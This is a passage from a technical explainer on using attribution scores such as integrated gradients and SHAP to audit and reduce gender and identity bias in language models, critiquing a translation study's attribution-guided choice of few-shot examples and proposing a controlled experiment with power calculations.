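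The usual faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, would not have revealed the problem in the random sequences. Scores on both were close to zero for all six methods, including the gradient, because the models' predictions hardly changed no matter which words the researchers removed.

### What no attribution score can guarantee

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy mathematical requirements that simpler methods violate. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these requirements do not guarantee correct conclusions about a model's behaviour, and can even make such conclusions harder to reach.

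Two hypothetical models each have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.7 at the actual value. Model B's output also starts at 0.5, but rises to 0.8 halfway along and then falls to 0.7. Integrated gradients give the input a score of 0.7 – 0.5 = 0.2 in both models, because the scores must add up to the total change in output. If the input increases slightly beyond 1 and each output continues its trend, A's output rises and B's falls. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

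The theorem extends this to any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart near a given input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". For any rule that decides between them using only the score,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the second. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

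The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change from the baseline) and linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions, but the plain gradient does not.
- The baseline lies outside the small range of inputs that the question is about.
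- The model could be any member of a varied family, including models like B that change direction outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size form such a family.

Because this is a worst-case result, real training might rarely produce models like B. The researchers therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well interpretability methods could predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The study did not include text.

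In the hate speech results, the mean version of integrated gradients, which keeps completeness up to a constant factor, detected biased verdicts fairly well on BERT but hardly at all on Qwen3-4B. The theorem allows either result, but it rules out relying on the method's mathematical properties instead of testing it on the model in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show which questions remain answerable. The gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change to an input affects the output. For larger changes, a researcher can make the change and observe the result. Suppose that a model's output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as its input, and that the question is whether changing the input by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability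 of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials on one input give a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed rises to about 20,000 when ten inputs can change together.

A swap test on "she" requires far less, because the only alternative of interest is "he". The theorem also does not apply to integrated gradients when the baseline is the sentence with "he", because the question is then about the baseline itself.

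*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it leaves no inputs unranked. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different inputs. In comments where "Muslim" and "mosque" usually occur together, one training run might produce a model that relies mostly on the first word, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two words unranked. A team can repeat the training with different random starting points to see how much a score on "Muslim" varies, and change both words together to see how much the model depends on the pair.

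### When the score becomes the target

A developer who finds high scores on identity words may train the model to lower those scores. The score then stops being independent evidence, because the training rewards a low score whether or not the bias is gone. Explanations can show no sign of bias even when the model is still biased. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify a model as fair.

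Even ordinary training can lower a score while making some forms of bias worse. When Wang and colleagues penalised BERT for its integrated-gradients scores on words for race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.64 to 2.98 percentage points, and the disparity in false negatives fell from 8.85 to 2.14. But the disparity in false positives rose from 1.04 to 3.34, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of the penalty separately for that measure. The penalty would therefore have made the model worse for a platform worried about censoring harmless comments.

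The researchers also tested whether attribution scores can still detect biased verdicts after such training. They recomputed the scores on versions of BERT that they had debiased for race with various attribution methods, and compared the new fairness correlations with those for ordinary BERT. Occlusion and most of the length-based scores, including the length of the gradient, did about as well as before and sometimes better. The length of integrated gradients, however, became somewhat less useful, particularly when the training penalty was also based on gradients. Attention became much less useful, especially in models debiased by penalising attention.

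A score can remain useful after training that pushes it down, because the fairness correlation depends on how verdicts rank by score, not on how high the scores are. If the penalty halved every score and left individual unfairness unchanged, the correlation would stay the same. An auditor who looked only at the average score would think that the bias had halved, but could still find the most biased verdicts by examining those with the highest scores. Earlier work was more pessimistic about auditing such models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its focus on the size of the scores alone.

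The re-test covered one small model and one type of bias. The researchers did not train any model to deceive an auditor, so the result doesn't show that occlusion would withstand a deliberate attempt. For ordinary debiasing, the result suggests using one attribution method in training and a different one in the audit, where occlusion is a better choice than attention. Checking whether the bias has fallen requires swap tests and measurements of group disparities on new comments.

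## Choosing few-shot examples by attribution score

In a 2023 study, Attanasio and colleagues used attribution scores on pronouns to choose the solved examples in a translation prompt. They tested two open, instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and mT0-XXL (13 billion). Both models are now long out of date, so the study matters mainly for its method and for how well its evidence supports its conclusions.

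With a zero-shot prompt (one containing no examples), Flan-T5 gave the right gender in 65.1% of WinoMT sentences in Spanish and 66.9% in German. The figures were 52.5% and 56.3% for mT0, and 55.2% and 48.3% for GPT-3.5. In Spanish, Flan-T5 had a small gap between men and women (7.2 points) but a stereotype gap of 35.1 points, so its performance depended heavily on whether the pronoun matched the job's stereotype. Smaller versions of Flan-T5 and mT0 translated too poorly to be useful.

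### From a pronoun's score to a prompt

The method has five steps:

1. Translate the WinoMT sentences with the model and find the profession in each translation.
2. Use integrated gradients to score how much the pronoun contributed to that word.
3. Collect the sentences with the lowest scores and draw four of them, balanced by gender and stereotype.
4. Have a native speaker translate the four sentences correctly.
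5. Put the four sentence pairs in the prompt, before the sentence to be translated.

The researchers expected a model to learn most from correct translations of sentences in which it would normally overlook the pronoun.

To find the profession in each translation, the researchers used a list with one masculine and one feminine form for each job. If the model translated "teacher" as *profesora*, they found no match, because their list had *maestra*. They located the profession in 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations and 39% of its German ones, and in 70% of mT0's Spanish translations and 49% of its German ones. The other translations got no score, so they could not supply examples.

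Integrated gradients give a vector for each pair of English and translated tokens. When a word had several tokens, the researchers kept the value with the largest magnitude for each component. They then took the length of the resulting vector, so the score has no sign. Computing the scores took 117 of the study's 184 hours of processor time, more than twice as long as the translations.

Each WinoMT sentence also mentions a second person whose gender it leaves open, such as the clerk in the sentence about the mechanic who won the lottery. The researchers tried three versions of the guided prompt, making the second person always feminine, always masculine, or randomly one or the other. For comparison, they drew four sentences at random, with the same balance of gender and stereotype, and translated them in the same way.

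### Does a low score mean an overlooked pronoun?

The method relies on low scores being a sign that the model ignored the pronoun. The table rearranges the study's averages so that each row compares "she" and "he" for the same kind of job.

| Model and language | Jobs held mostly by | Score, "she" | Score, "he" | Accuracy, "she" | Accuracy, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | men | 0.174 | 0.162 | 39% | 95% |
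| Flan-T5, Spanish | women | 0.161 | 0.150 | 76% | 80% |
| Flan-T5, German | men | 0.254 | 0.149 | 68% | 80% |
| Flan-T5, German | women | 0.266 | 0.221 | 65% | 77% |
| mT0, Spanish | men | 0.201 | 0.189 | 12% | 94% |
| mT0, Spanish | women | 0.203 | 0.177 | 37% | 86% |
| mT0, German | men | 0.199 | 0.165 | 22% | 92% |
| mT0, German | women | 0.244 | 0.210 | 39% | 86% |

In every row, "she" has the higher score and the lower accuracy. For Flan-T5 in German, the four groups rank in opposite order on the two measures. Scores range from 0.266 for women in stereotypically female jobs, where accuracy is 65%, to 0.149 for men in stereotypically male jobs, where accuracy is 80%.

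This doesn't refute the method, since a model with a masculine default can translate "he" correctly without relying on the pronoun. But it means the lowest scores overall can't be treated as the most likely errors, because many of them belong to correctly translated sentences about men. Balancing the four examples by gender reduces the problem, although two are still about men.

Attanasio and colleagues also scored the first word of each sentence, "The", as a control. Its average score was higher than the pronoun's in 9 of the 16 groups and equal in another. The control is imperfect because "The" is sometimes the profession's article and attribution methods can favour the first position. Even so, a pronoun score of 0.2 means little by itself if an article often scores as high.

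A better test compares right and wrong translations of sentences with the same pronoun. For sentences about women, the pronoun's average score differed by about 14% between the two, both in jobs that fit the stereotype and in jobs that don't. But the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The table gives the differences as –14.23% and –13.80%, and according to its caption, positive values mean a higher score in correct translations. By that rule, the pronoun scored lower when the model got a woman's gender right. The text gives the opposite reading, that the models attended less to the pronoun when they got her gender wrong. Attanasio and colleagues left the contradiction in the published conference version.

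The choice of examples depends on whether the text or the caption is correct. If the text is right, low-scoring sentences about women are mistranslated more often, as the method requires. If the caption is right, the lowest-scoring sentences tend to be ones the model already translates correctly.

The group averages don't show which sign is correct. Among sentences with "she", Flan-T5 had a higher attribution score for the kind of job on which it was less accurate, in both languages, while mT0 had a higher score for the kind on which it was more accurate. The code repository of Attanasio and colleagues lists the attribution scores for both models and languages as released, so recomputing the averages for right and wrong translations would determine the sign.

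Even if the text is right, calling the score a "reliable proxy" is too strong. A 14% difference is only about 0.03 for a score of 0.2. The paper also reports averages without their spread, so low scores might identify most of the errors, or the scores of right and wrong translations might overlap so much that a low score is weak evidence of an error in any one sentence.

The 240 WinoMT sentences with "they" offer some support for the text's claim that scores are higher in correct translations of sentences about women. In Flan-T5's Spanish translations, the median score on the pronoun was 0.09 when the profession was translated as masculine and 0.16 when it was translated as feminine. The feminine translations also had the higher median in German, and in both languages for mT0. If scores are generally higher in feminine translations, they should also be higher in correct translations of sentences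 about women. But the evidence is thin because each model produced only about 10 to 26 feminine translations per language.

### What else the score could be measuring

The "they" sentences also suggest another explanation for the low scores in masculine translations, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had overlooked the pronoun. "They" gives no more reason to write the feminine than the masculine, so the higher score in feminine translations of these sentences can't mean that the model used the pronoun's gender better. The score may be higher whenever the output is feminine, whatever caused the model to choose that form. This is an inference from the published averages, and the study did not test it.

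Only sentences about men can distinguish the two explanations, because a correct translation of a sentence about a woman is also a feminine one. For sentences about men, the score should be higher in correct translations if it reflects use of the pronoun, and higher in wrong ones if it reflects the feminine form. Assuming the text gives the right sign, the score was 5.0% higher in wrong translations of men in stereotypically female jobs, which fits the feminine-form explanation. It was 2.6% lower in wrong translations of men in stereotypically male jobs, but that average comes from few errors, since the models got 80% to 95% of those sentences right.

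How the researchers combined tokens may be part of the reason. The German for a female mechanic, *Mechanikerin*, is the masculine *Mechaniker* with an added ending, which the model may process as an extra token. Because the researchers kept the largest value for each component, an extra token can raise a word's score but, other things being equal, can't lower it. In the table above, the score for "she" exceeds the score for "he" by 0.034 to 0.105 in German but only 0.011 to 0.026 in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces the final *-o* with *-a*. The difference between the languages may have other causes, but comparing only words with the same number of tokens would be an easy way to check whether the extra tokens contribute.

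The higher scores may also come from the profession itself rather than from the feminine ending, because Flan-T5 always made some professions in the "they" sentences feminine, such as nurse and receptionist, and always made others masculine, such as chef and chemist.

Manna and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, with weaker attention to masculine pronouns than to feminine ones. They measured it in correctly translated pairs, so the internal score differed even though the pronoun matters in both sentences. They suggest that the model has to use "she" actively to override its masculine default. If so, the higher score for feminine pronouns would reflect real use. The pattern is not universal, though. In NLLB-200, they found that some attention heads responded more to masculine pronouns and others to feminine ones.

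A swap test could distinguish between the explanations for the attribution score. The test would replace "she" with "he" in sentences that have a feminine translation. If the translation becomes masculine, the pronoun decided the gender. If it stays feminine, as it perhaps would for many sentences about housekeepers, the job was enough to make it feminine. The table shows the scores that each explanation predicts.

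| Pronoun | Translation | After the swap | If the score reflects use of the pronoun | If it reflects the feminine form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | feminine | masculine | high | high |
| "she" | feminine | feminine | low | high |
| "she" | masculine | masculine | low | low |
| "he" | masculine | feminine | high | low |
| "he" | masculine | masculine | low | low |

The most useful comparison is between the top two rows, because the pronoun and the form of the output are the same in both. If their scores don't differ, the score doesn't detect whether the model uses the pronoun. WinoMT already contains the necessary sentence pairs, so the researchers could have run this test on the translations they had already made. Measuring how much the probability of the feminine form changes could refine the test, since the pronoun can affect this probability without changing the final translation.

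A contrastive score would also help, because swapping the masculine and feminine forms changes its sign but not its size. Attanasio and colleagues computed their scores with a toolkit that already supported such comparisons. The paper introducing it, *Inseq* (2023), includes a test of translation from Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender. The model wrote "she" in only 5 of 49 sentences about different occupations, and the toolkit compared the attributions for "She" and "He" as translations of the same pronoun.

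### Did the score choose better examples?

The study's main result is for Flan-T5 in Spanish. Accuracy was 65.1% without examples, 68.9% with random examples and 72.2% with guided ones. The gap between men and women fell from 7.2 points without examples to 4.1 with random ones and 2.1 with guided ones, and the stereotype gap fell from 35.1 to 22.2 and 19.6. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that the score can be a reliable signal for making translations fairer.

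The 72.2% figure, however, comes from the best of the three guided prompts, the one in which the second person was always a woman. The researchers compared that prompt with a single random prompt, in which the second person's gender varied. The paper's appendix has the full results. A negative gap means that the model did better on women, or on people in jobs that don't fit the stereotype.

| Model and language | Examples | Second person | Accuracy | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap |
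|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | none | – | 65.6% | 6.7 | 34.3 |
| | random | mixed | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| | guided | mixed | 68.7% | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| | guided | feminine | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| | guided | masculine | 70.3% | 3.4 | 24.1 |
| Flan-T5, German | none | – | 67.5% | 2.3 | –1.2 |
| | random | mixed | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| | guided | mixed | 64.5% | –6.8 | –7.4 |
| | guided | feminine | 65.1% | –6.1 | –8.2 |
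| | guided | masculine | 69.8% | 2.3 | –10.4 |
| mT0, Spanish | none | – | 51.9% | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| | random | mixed | 46.6% | 25.1 | 11.7 |
| | guided | mixed | 60.6% | 11.9 | 26.5 |
| | guided | feminine | 60.8% | 9.9 | 21.1 |
| | guided | masculine | 58.2% | 16.0 | 31.0 |

The fair comparison is between the random and guided prompts with a mixed second person. In that comparison, the advantage of using the score disappears for Flan-T5 in Spanish. Accuracy was 68.7% with guided examples and 68.9% with random ones, a difference of about eight sentences. The gap between men and women was about the same, but the stereotype gap was 2.3 points smaller with guided examples.

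In German, the model was 2.9 points less accurate with the guided examples than with the random ones, and a gap in favour of men became a slightly larger one in favour of women. But the stereotype gap was 24.4 points with the random examples and only 7.4 points, in the opposite direction, with the guided ones. Someone mainly concerned about stereotypes would prefer the guided prompt to the random one, even though the model had the smallest gaps and the highest accuracy without any examples.

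The guided examples did much better than the random ones only with mT0 in Spanish, where they raised accuracy from 46.6% to 60.6% and cut the gap between men and women by more than half. All three guided prompts beat the random one by at least 11 points, so this result doesn't depend on picking the best version. However, part of the difference arises because the random prompt lowered accuracy by 5.3 points from the zero-shot level, while the guided prompt raised it by 8.7. A different random set might not have disrupted the Spanish translations as much. mT0 was generally unreliable with examples in the prompt. In German, its answers were almost always empty or in the wrong language, and the researchers could not report results.

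The second person's gender affected the results about as much as choosing examples by score supposedly did. Flan-T5's accuracy varied across the three guided prompts by 3.5 points in Spanish and 5.3 in German, while the reported advantages over random examples were 3.3 and 2.4 points. The best version was feminine in Spanish but masculine in German, so a user could not have known beforehand which to choose. In both languages, the mixed version did worse than the other two, although one might expect it to fall between them. Chance differences between prompts may explain this.

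Picking the best of several results on the test set also inflates the estimate. If three equally good prompts have accuracies that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average score about 1.7 points above their true accuracy. A fair procedure would choose the version using separate sentences, or also take the best of three results for the random examples.

The researchers tested significance by repeatedly drawing 30% of the test sentences and comparing the two prompts on them. Guided examples gave significantly higher accuracy in both Spanish (p ≤ 0.01) and German (p ≤ 0.05). This is good evidence that one particular prompt was better than another on WinoMT sentences. It can't show that choosing examples by score produces better prompts in general, because the test varied the sentences to be translated but kept the examples fixed. Testing the general claim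 would take many random draws of the examples.

The baselines are also somewhat uncertain, because the main text and the appendix report different numbers. Flan-T5's zero-shot accuracy in Spanish is 65.1% in the main text and 65.6% in the appendix. mT0's stereotype gap in Spanish differs more, at 42.7 in one and 33.8 in the other. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies. Anyone trying to measure an improvement of two or three points would first need to know how much results vary between runs of the same prompt.

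In Spanish, all four sets of examples improved Flan-T5's accuracy by at least 3 points and reduced its stereotype gap by at least 10. Showing this model a few examples with men and women translated correctly therefore helped, however the researchers chose the examples. In German, only one of the four sets improved accuracy. Choosing examples by attribution score has not been shown to help Flan-T5. It plausibly helped mT0, but this was only weakly tested.

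### What the model may have learned from the examples

The guided examples may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. In one sentence about a female clerk, Flan-T5 first wrote *el secretario*, a male secretary. With the guided examples it wrote *la empleada*, which has the right job and gender. Attanasio and colleagues attribute the better word to the examples containing "clerk". Two sets of four sentences can easily differ in the professions they include, so some of the difference between prompts may come from vocabulary.

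The selection procedure could add to this. Guided examples had to come from sentences in which the model used a translation on the researchers' list, because only those sentences had scores. The paper describes the random examples as a sample from WinoMT and does not mention this restriction. If the random examples were not restricted in the same way, the two sets differed in more than their scores. A stricter control would draw the random examples from the scored sentences and match their professions to those in the guided set.

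The improvement was also uneven. In 348 Spanish translations, the researchers counted 235 corrections in sentences that go against the stereotype and 80 in sentences that fit it. The gap between men and women narrowed for some professions, such as appraisers (from 41 to 17 points), and widened for others, such as farmers (from 38 to 70). For veterinarians, teenagers, residents and advisors, it widened from 17 to 56 points. Because these four words have identical figures, each probably depends on very few sentences, so the results for single professions are probably not reliable.

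The study measured general translation quality only for prompts without examples. In the sentence about the clerk, the guided prompt corrected her gender but also changed the carpenter from *carpintero* to *carpentero*, which is not a Spanish word. One error doesn't show that quality fell overall, but a developer would need to check, because WinoMT measures only the gender of the profession.

### Later work on choosing examples

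No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a current model. Later studies of gender in translation have used interpretability scores to explain a model's choices, not to select examples. Hackenbuchner and colleagues, for example, did not then change the prompt. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2 and its descendants without examples because they wanted to study the models' own behaviour rather than find the best prompt.

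Attanasio and colleagues scored the pronoun in a sentence while the model translated it, and assumed that the sentence would make a good example for translating other sentences. Work on few-shot prompting in general has since mostly moved to scores that try to measure how useful an example is when it is in the prompt.

*DETAIL* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that word attributions can do this. In one test, the researchers gave a model 20 solved examples, used different methods to choose 10 to remove, and measured accuracy on 120 new questions. Choosing by integrated gradients, with the scores of all the words in each example added up, gave accuracy close to that of removing examples at random. The paper's own method did better than all the others. The researchers suggest that methods designed for single words don't work well on whole examples. The test did not involve bias or a score on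 one chosen word, so it is only indirect evidence about the pronoun score.

*DemoShapley* (2024) comes closest to reducing bias. It computes Shapley values for whole examples instead of words. The researchers used it to choose examples for predicting people's income, with gender as the sensitive attribute and 16 or 32 examples in the prompt. They varied how unequally high incomes were distributed between men and women in the examples, but kept the test data equal. More unequal examples generally led to more biased predictions, but the examples selected by DemoShapley produced less bias than those chosen by other methods, and accuracy was high. This supports choosing examples by their contribution, but does not show whether the model's use of a gender word is a good guide.

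Computing such contributions can be slow, because the model has to run with many different sets of examples. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to estimate how the output would change with different examples, instead of running the model each time. It then combines the estimates for many random subsets into a score for each example. This made selection up to 37.7 times faster on models with up to 34 billion parameters, and the chosen examples did 11% better on average than those selected by existing embedding-based methods. These gradients predict an example's effect on the answer, which is closer to what a developer needs than the gradient on a pronoun. However, the researchers aimed to improve task performance, not to reduce bias.

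A recent robotics study has a design that would suit the translation problem. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations of a task and draws 60 random sets of five. The researchers run the robot ten times with each set and fit a linear model to the success rates:

$$\hat{V}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \hat{\varphi}_i$$

Here $\hat{V}(S)$ is the predicted success rate with the set $S$, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $\hat{\varphi}_i$ is the estimated contribution of demonstration $i$. Each demonstration appears in about 15 of the 60 sets, so its estimate doesn't depend on a single set. The researchers then compare the five demonstrations with the highest scores, the five with the lowest, random sets, and the five most similar to the current task.

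Attanasio and colleagues tested only the low end of their score. A simple check would have been to test the sentences with the highest pronoun scores too. If low-scoring sentences work because the model makes little use of the pronoun in them, high-scoring sentences from the same groups should help less. If both kinds beat random examples, or neither does, the pronoun is probably not the reason. They could also have tried sentences that the model had mistranslated, which WinoMT's scoring program identifies without attributions.

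Measuring each example's effect on translation would take more human work than using the pronoun score. A team with 20 candidate sentences would have to translate all 20 before testing them in prompts, whereas the pronoun score requires translating only the four selected. For short sentences like these, 16 more translations are little extra work. The pronoun score would save more where translators are scarce or the examples are long documents, but nobody has yet tested it in such cases. Measuring the effect on translation would also take a moderate amount of computation, since testing 60 sets on 200 sentences each requires 12,000 machine translations, about three times the size of WinoMT.

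## Finding out whether the score deserves the credit

The fourth link in the case for guided debiasing is that an intervention works better with the score than without it. Testing this takes many prompts that differ only in how the team chose the examples, because any two sets of examples can give different results by chance. The like-for-like comparison in the translation study used only one prompt of each kind, which is too few to show whether the score helps.

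### Seven prompts to compare

For translation from English into Spanish, the experiment needs seven arms, or versions of the prompt. Five of them contain four solved examples each.

| Arm | What the team adds to the prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | nothing | – | – |
| Instruction | a request to take each person's gender from the pronoun | no examples | the effect of simply asking |
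| Random | random sentences | no examples | the effect of seeing any correct translations |
| Errors | sentences that the model mistranslated | random | the value of knowing where the model fails |
| Swap test | sentences in which swapping "she" and "he" changed the output least | random | the value of measuring the pronoun's effect directly |
| Lowest score | sentences with the lowest attribution on the pronoun | random | the value of the score (link 4) |
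| Highest score | sentences with the highest attribution on the pronoun | lowest score | whether the direction of the score matters |

If the lowest-score examples beat the random ones, link 4 holds. But the score is only worth computing if those examples also beat the errors and the swap-test examples, both of which a team can find without access to the model's internals. They should also beat the plain instruction, which requires no translator. In hate speech detection, the verdict should not depend on the identity word, so the swap-test arm would contain the comments with the largest change, and the two score arms would swap roles.

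All five sets of examples should come from the same pool of sentences that have an attribution score. Each prompt should include a man and a woman in jobs that fit the stereotype, and a man and a woman in jobs that don't. The team should also control the gender of the second person in each sentence, such as the clerk, for instance by using two women and two men in every prompt. It should match the professions and sentence lengths across arms as closely as it can, and the translator shouldn't know which arm a sentence belongs to.

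Small features of the examples can matter. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five small models a single solved example of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For most of them, accuracy depended significantly on which answer the example showed. Similarly, a set of examples with more women than men could push a translation model towards feminine forms regardless of the pronoun.

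The examples also have to stay in the same place in the prompt. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that moving an unchanged block of examples from the start of a prompt to the end can reverse almost half of a model's predictions. The paper puts the largest change in accuracy at 20 percentage points in one passage and at 50 in another.

### Two sources of chance

The first source of chance is the choice of test sentences. If a model translates a share $p$ of $N$ sentences correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

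$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{3{,}888}} \approx 0.007$$

for an accuracy of 70% on the whole of WinoMT, or about 0.7 percentage points. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because sentences built from the same template tend to be right or wrong together.

The second source is the choice of examples. If accuracy varies between random sets of four examples with a standard deviation of 3 points, two random sets will differ by at least 3.3 points about 44% of the time. Attanasio and colleagues reported a 3.3-point advantage for their best guided prompt in Spanish.

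Resampling the test sentences, as they did to test significance, covers only the first source. To cover the second, the team has to draw many sets in each arm and treat each set's accuracy as one observation.

The number of draws per arm depends on the standard deviation between draws, $\sigma$, and the smallest advantage worth detecting, $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

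The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of size $\delta$ if it exists. With $\sigma = \delta = 3$ points, each arm needs about 16 draws. Detecting an advantage of 1.5 points would take about 63 per arm.

The team can draw each set of four sentences from the lowest tenth of scores within each combination of gender and stereotype, since always taking the four lowest-scoring sentences would give the same set. If no sentence is used twice, 16 draws require 64 human translations per arm, or 320 for the five arms with examples. Testing those 80 prompts on 3,000 sentences each takes 240,000 machine translations. Testing each prompt on a new random sample of 1,000 sentences would raise the number of draws needed per arm only from 16 to about 20, because most of the uncertainty comes from the examples.

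The team should also decide beforehand that the main comparison is between the lowest-score and random arms. Seven arms give 21 possible pairs, and about one would look significant at the 5% level even if all the prompts were equally good.

### How much the choice and order of examples matter

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, drew ten sets of examples for each of several tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and solving maths problems, and put each set in ten different orders. Across 15 models, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.25 points when they changed the set and kept the order fixed, and 1.97 points when they changed only the order. If the two effects are independent, their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.25^2 + 1.97^2} = 3.0$ points.

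Averaging over orders can therefore save human work. If the team tests each set in four orders, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 points and 11 draws are enough. Each arm then needs more machine translation runs (44 instead of 16) but fewer human translations (44 instead of 64).

Larger models were usually somewhat less sensitive. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, the only closed model in the study, varied more with the order of the examples (2.3 points) than with the choice of examples (2.0). The study did not include the leading models, and its prompts had between 8 and 28 examples. A team using four examples should therefore first run a few random draws on its own model to estimate the spread. If the standard deviation is 6 points, detecting a 3-point advantage takes 63 draws per arm.

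Other recent studies also found that results vary with the choice and order of examples. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of how well language models trace links between software requirements, drew random sets of examples with five seeds and ran each set five times. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets gave worse results than using no examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested examples that include worked reasoning, in five random orders. On reasoning tasks, accuracy depended more on the order as the number of examples grew, whereas earlier work on other tasks had found the opposite. Adding examples therefore doesn't reliably reduce the variation.

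The arms may also differ in spread. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) tests Gemma-2, a small open model, with random examples and with examples similar to the question. On one classification task with five examples, average accuracy was 68.0% with random examples and 91.5% with similar ones, and the reported spread fell from 7.1 to 1.2. A score could also be useful if it made bad sets rarer, even if it barely changed the average. Similarity is also a possible confounder, because sentences with low scores might resemble the test sentences more than random ones do.

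Reordering the examples is a simple alternative to using the attribution score. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a development set, a separate set of labelled questions, and kept the best one. About 250 questions were enough to find an order that did nearly as well on the test set as the best one tried. Four examples have only 24 possible orders. If accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, the best would be on average 3.8 points better than a typical one, which is more than the reported advantage of the guided examples in Spanish. But the gain doesn't carry over to other tasks. The best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average for another.

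### What prompts achieve without a score

Wang and colleagues tried several prompts in their hate speech study. The few-shot prompt for race contained one toxic and one harmless comment about each group. In the fairness instruction, they told the model not to rely on racial stereotypes or biases, and in a third prompt they asked it to imagine a world without racial bias. The table shows average individual unfairness for race on Civil Comments, in percentage points.

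| Prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.13 | 2.55 | 3.27 |
| Few-shot examples | 1.39 | 3.18 | 4.23 |
| Imagined world without bias | 2.65 | 2.98 | 2.54 |
| Fairness instruction | 1.35 | 2.02 | 2.45 |

The examples made both Qwen models more accurate but less fair, even though the examples were balanced between the groups. They made Llama fairer. Each model's fairness changed in the same direction for race, gender and religion, and on both collections of comments, so one unlucky set of examples probably doesn't explain the results. The effect of examples seems to depend on the model. The fairness instruction lowered individual unfairness in all of these cases.

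These results show why the experiment needs the arms without examples. If a score-guided set of examples brought Qwen3-4B's unfairness down to 2.6, the score would look valuable compared with the few-shot figure of 3.18. But the team would have done as well with no examples and better with one sentence of instruction.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer can have a larger effect. Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, used 15,556 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. One question describes an African American and a Caucasian student, says that one wants an A and the other just wants to pass, and asks who wants the A. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

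$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{m} - 1\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of answers that name one of the groups and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no overall lean towards stereotypes, and 1 means that every answer is stereotyped.

GPT-3.5 Turbo started with a bias score of 0.136 and an accuracy of 69.8%. When the researchers first asked it to explain which answers relied on invalid assumptions, the score fell to 0.045 and accuracy rose to 83.8%. When they instead let it answer, then told it to remove bias and answer again, the score fell to 0.023 and accuracy rose to 82.1%. The score's formula implies that the share of wrong answers fitting the stereotype also fell, from about 73% to 64% with explanation and 56% with re-prompting, so the model did more than say "can't be determined" more often.

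Some of the improvement from re-prompting may come from answering twice. A matched control would ask the model to answer again without mentioning bias. Also, none of the questions could be answered from the text, so a model could score well by always declining to choose.

*DeCAP* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2025) tested this weakness by adding questions that the text does answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, an instruction to avoid stereotypes and choose "unknown" when information is missing raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 31.7% to 84.6%. On answerable questions, the instruction lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 57.2%, and explanation lowered it to 54.0%. A sentence that calls a mechanic "she" is like an answerable question because the pronoun gives the gender, so a general warning about stereotypes might make a translation model avoid the feminine form even when it is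 correct. The instruction arm should therefore tell the model to use the pronoun, and the team should also check sentences with "they".

*DeCAP* first estimates whether the text answers the question. It then adds an instruction suited to that case and a neutral sentence that another model writes for the question. Bae and colleagues also tested versions with only one of these additions, and a version with a neutral sentence picked at random from an existing collection. The figures are averages over eight models on BBQ, and the bias score here runs up to 100.

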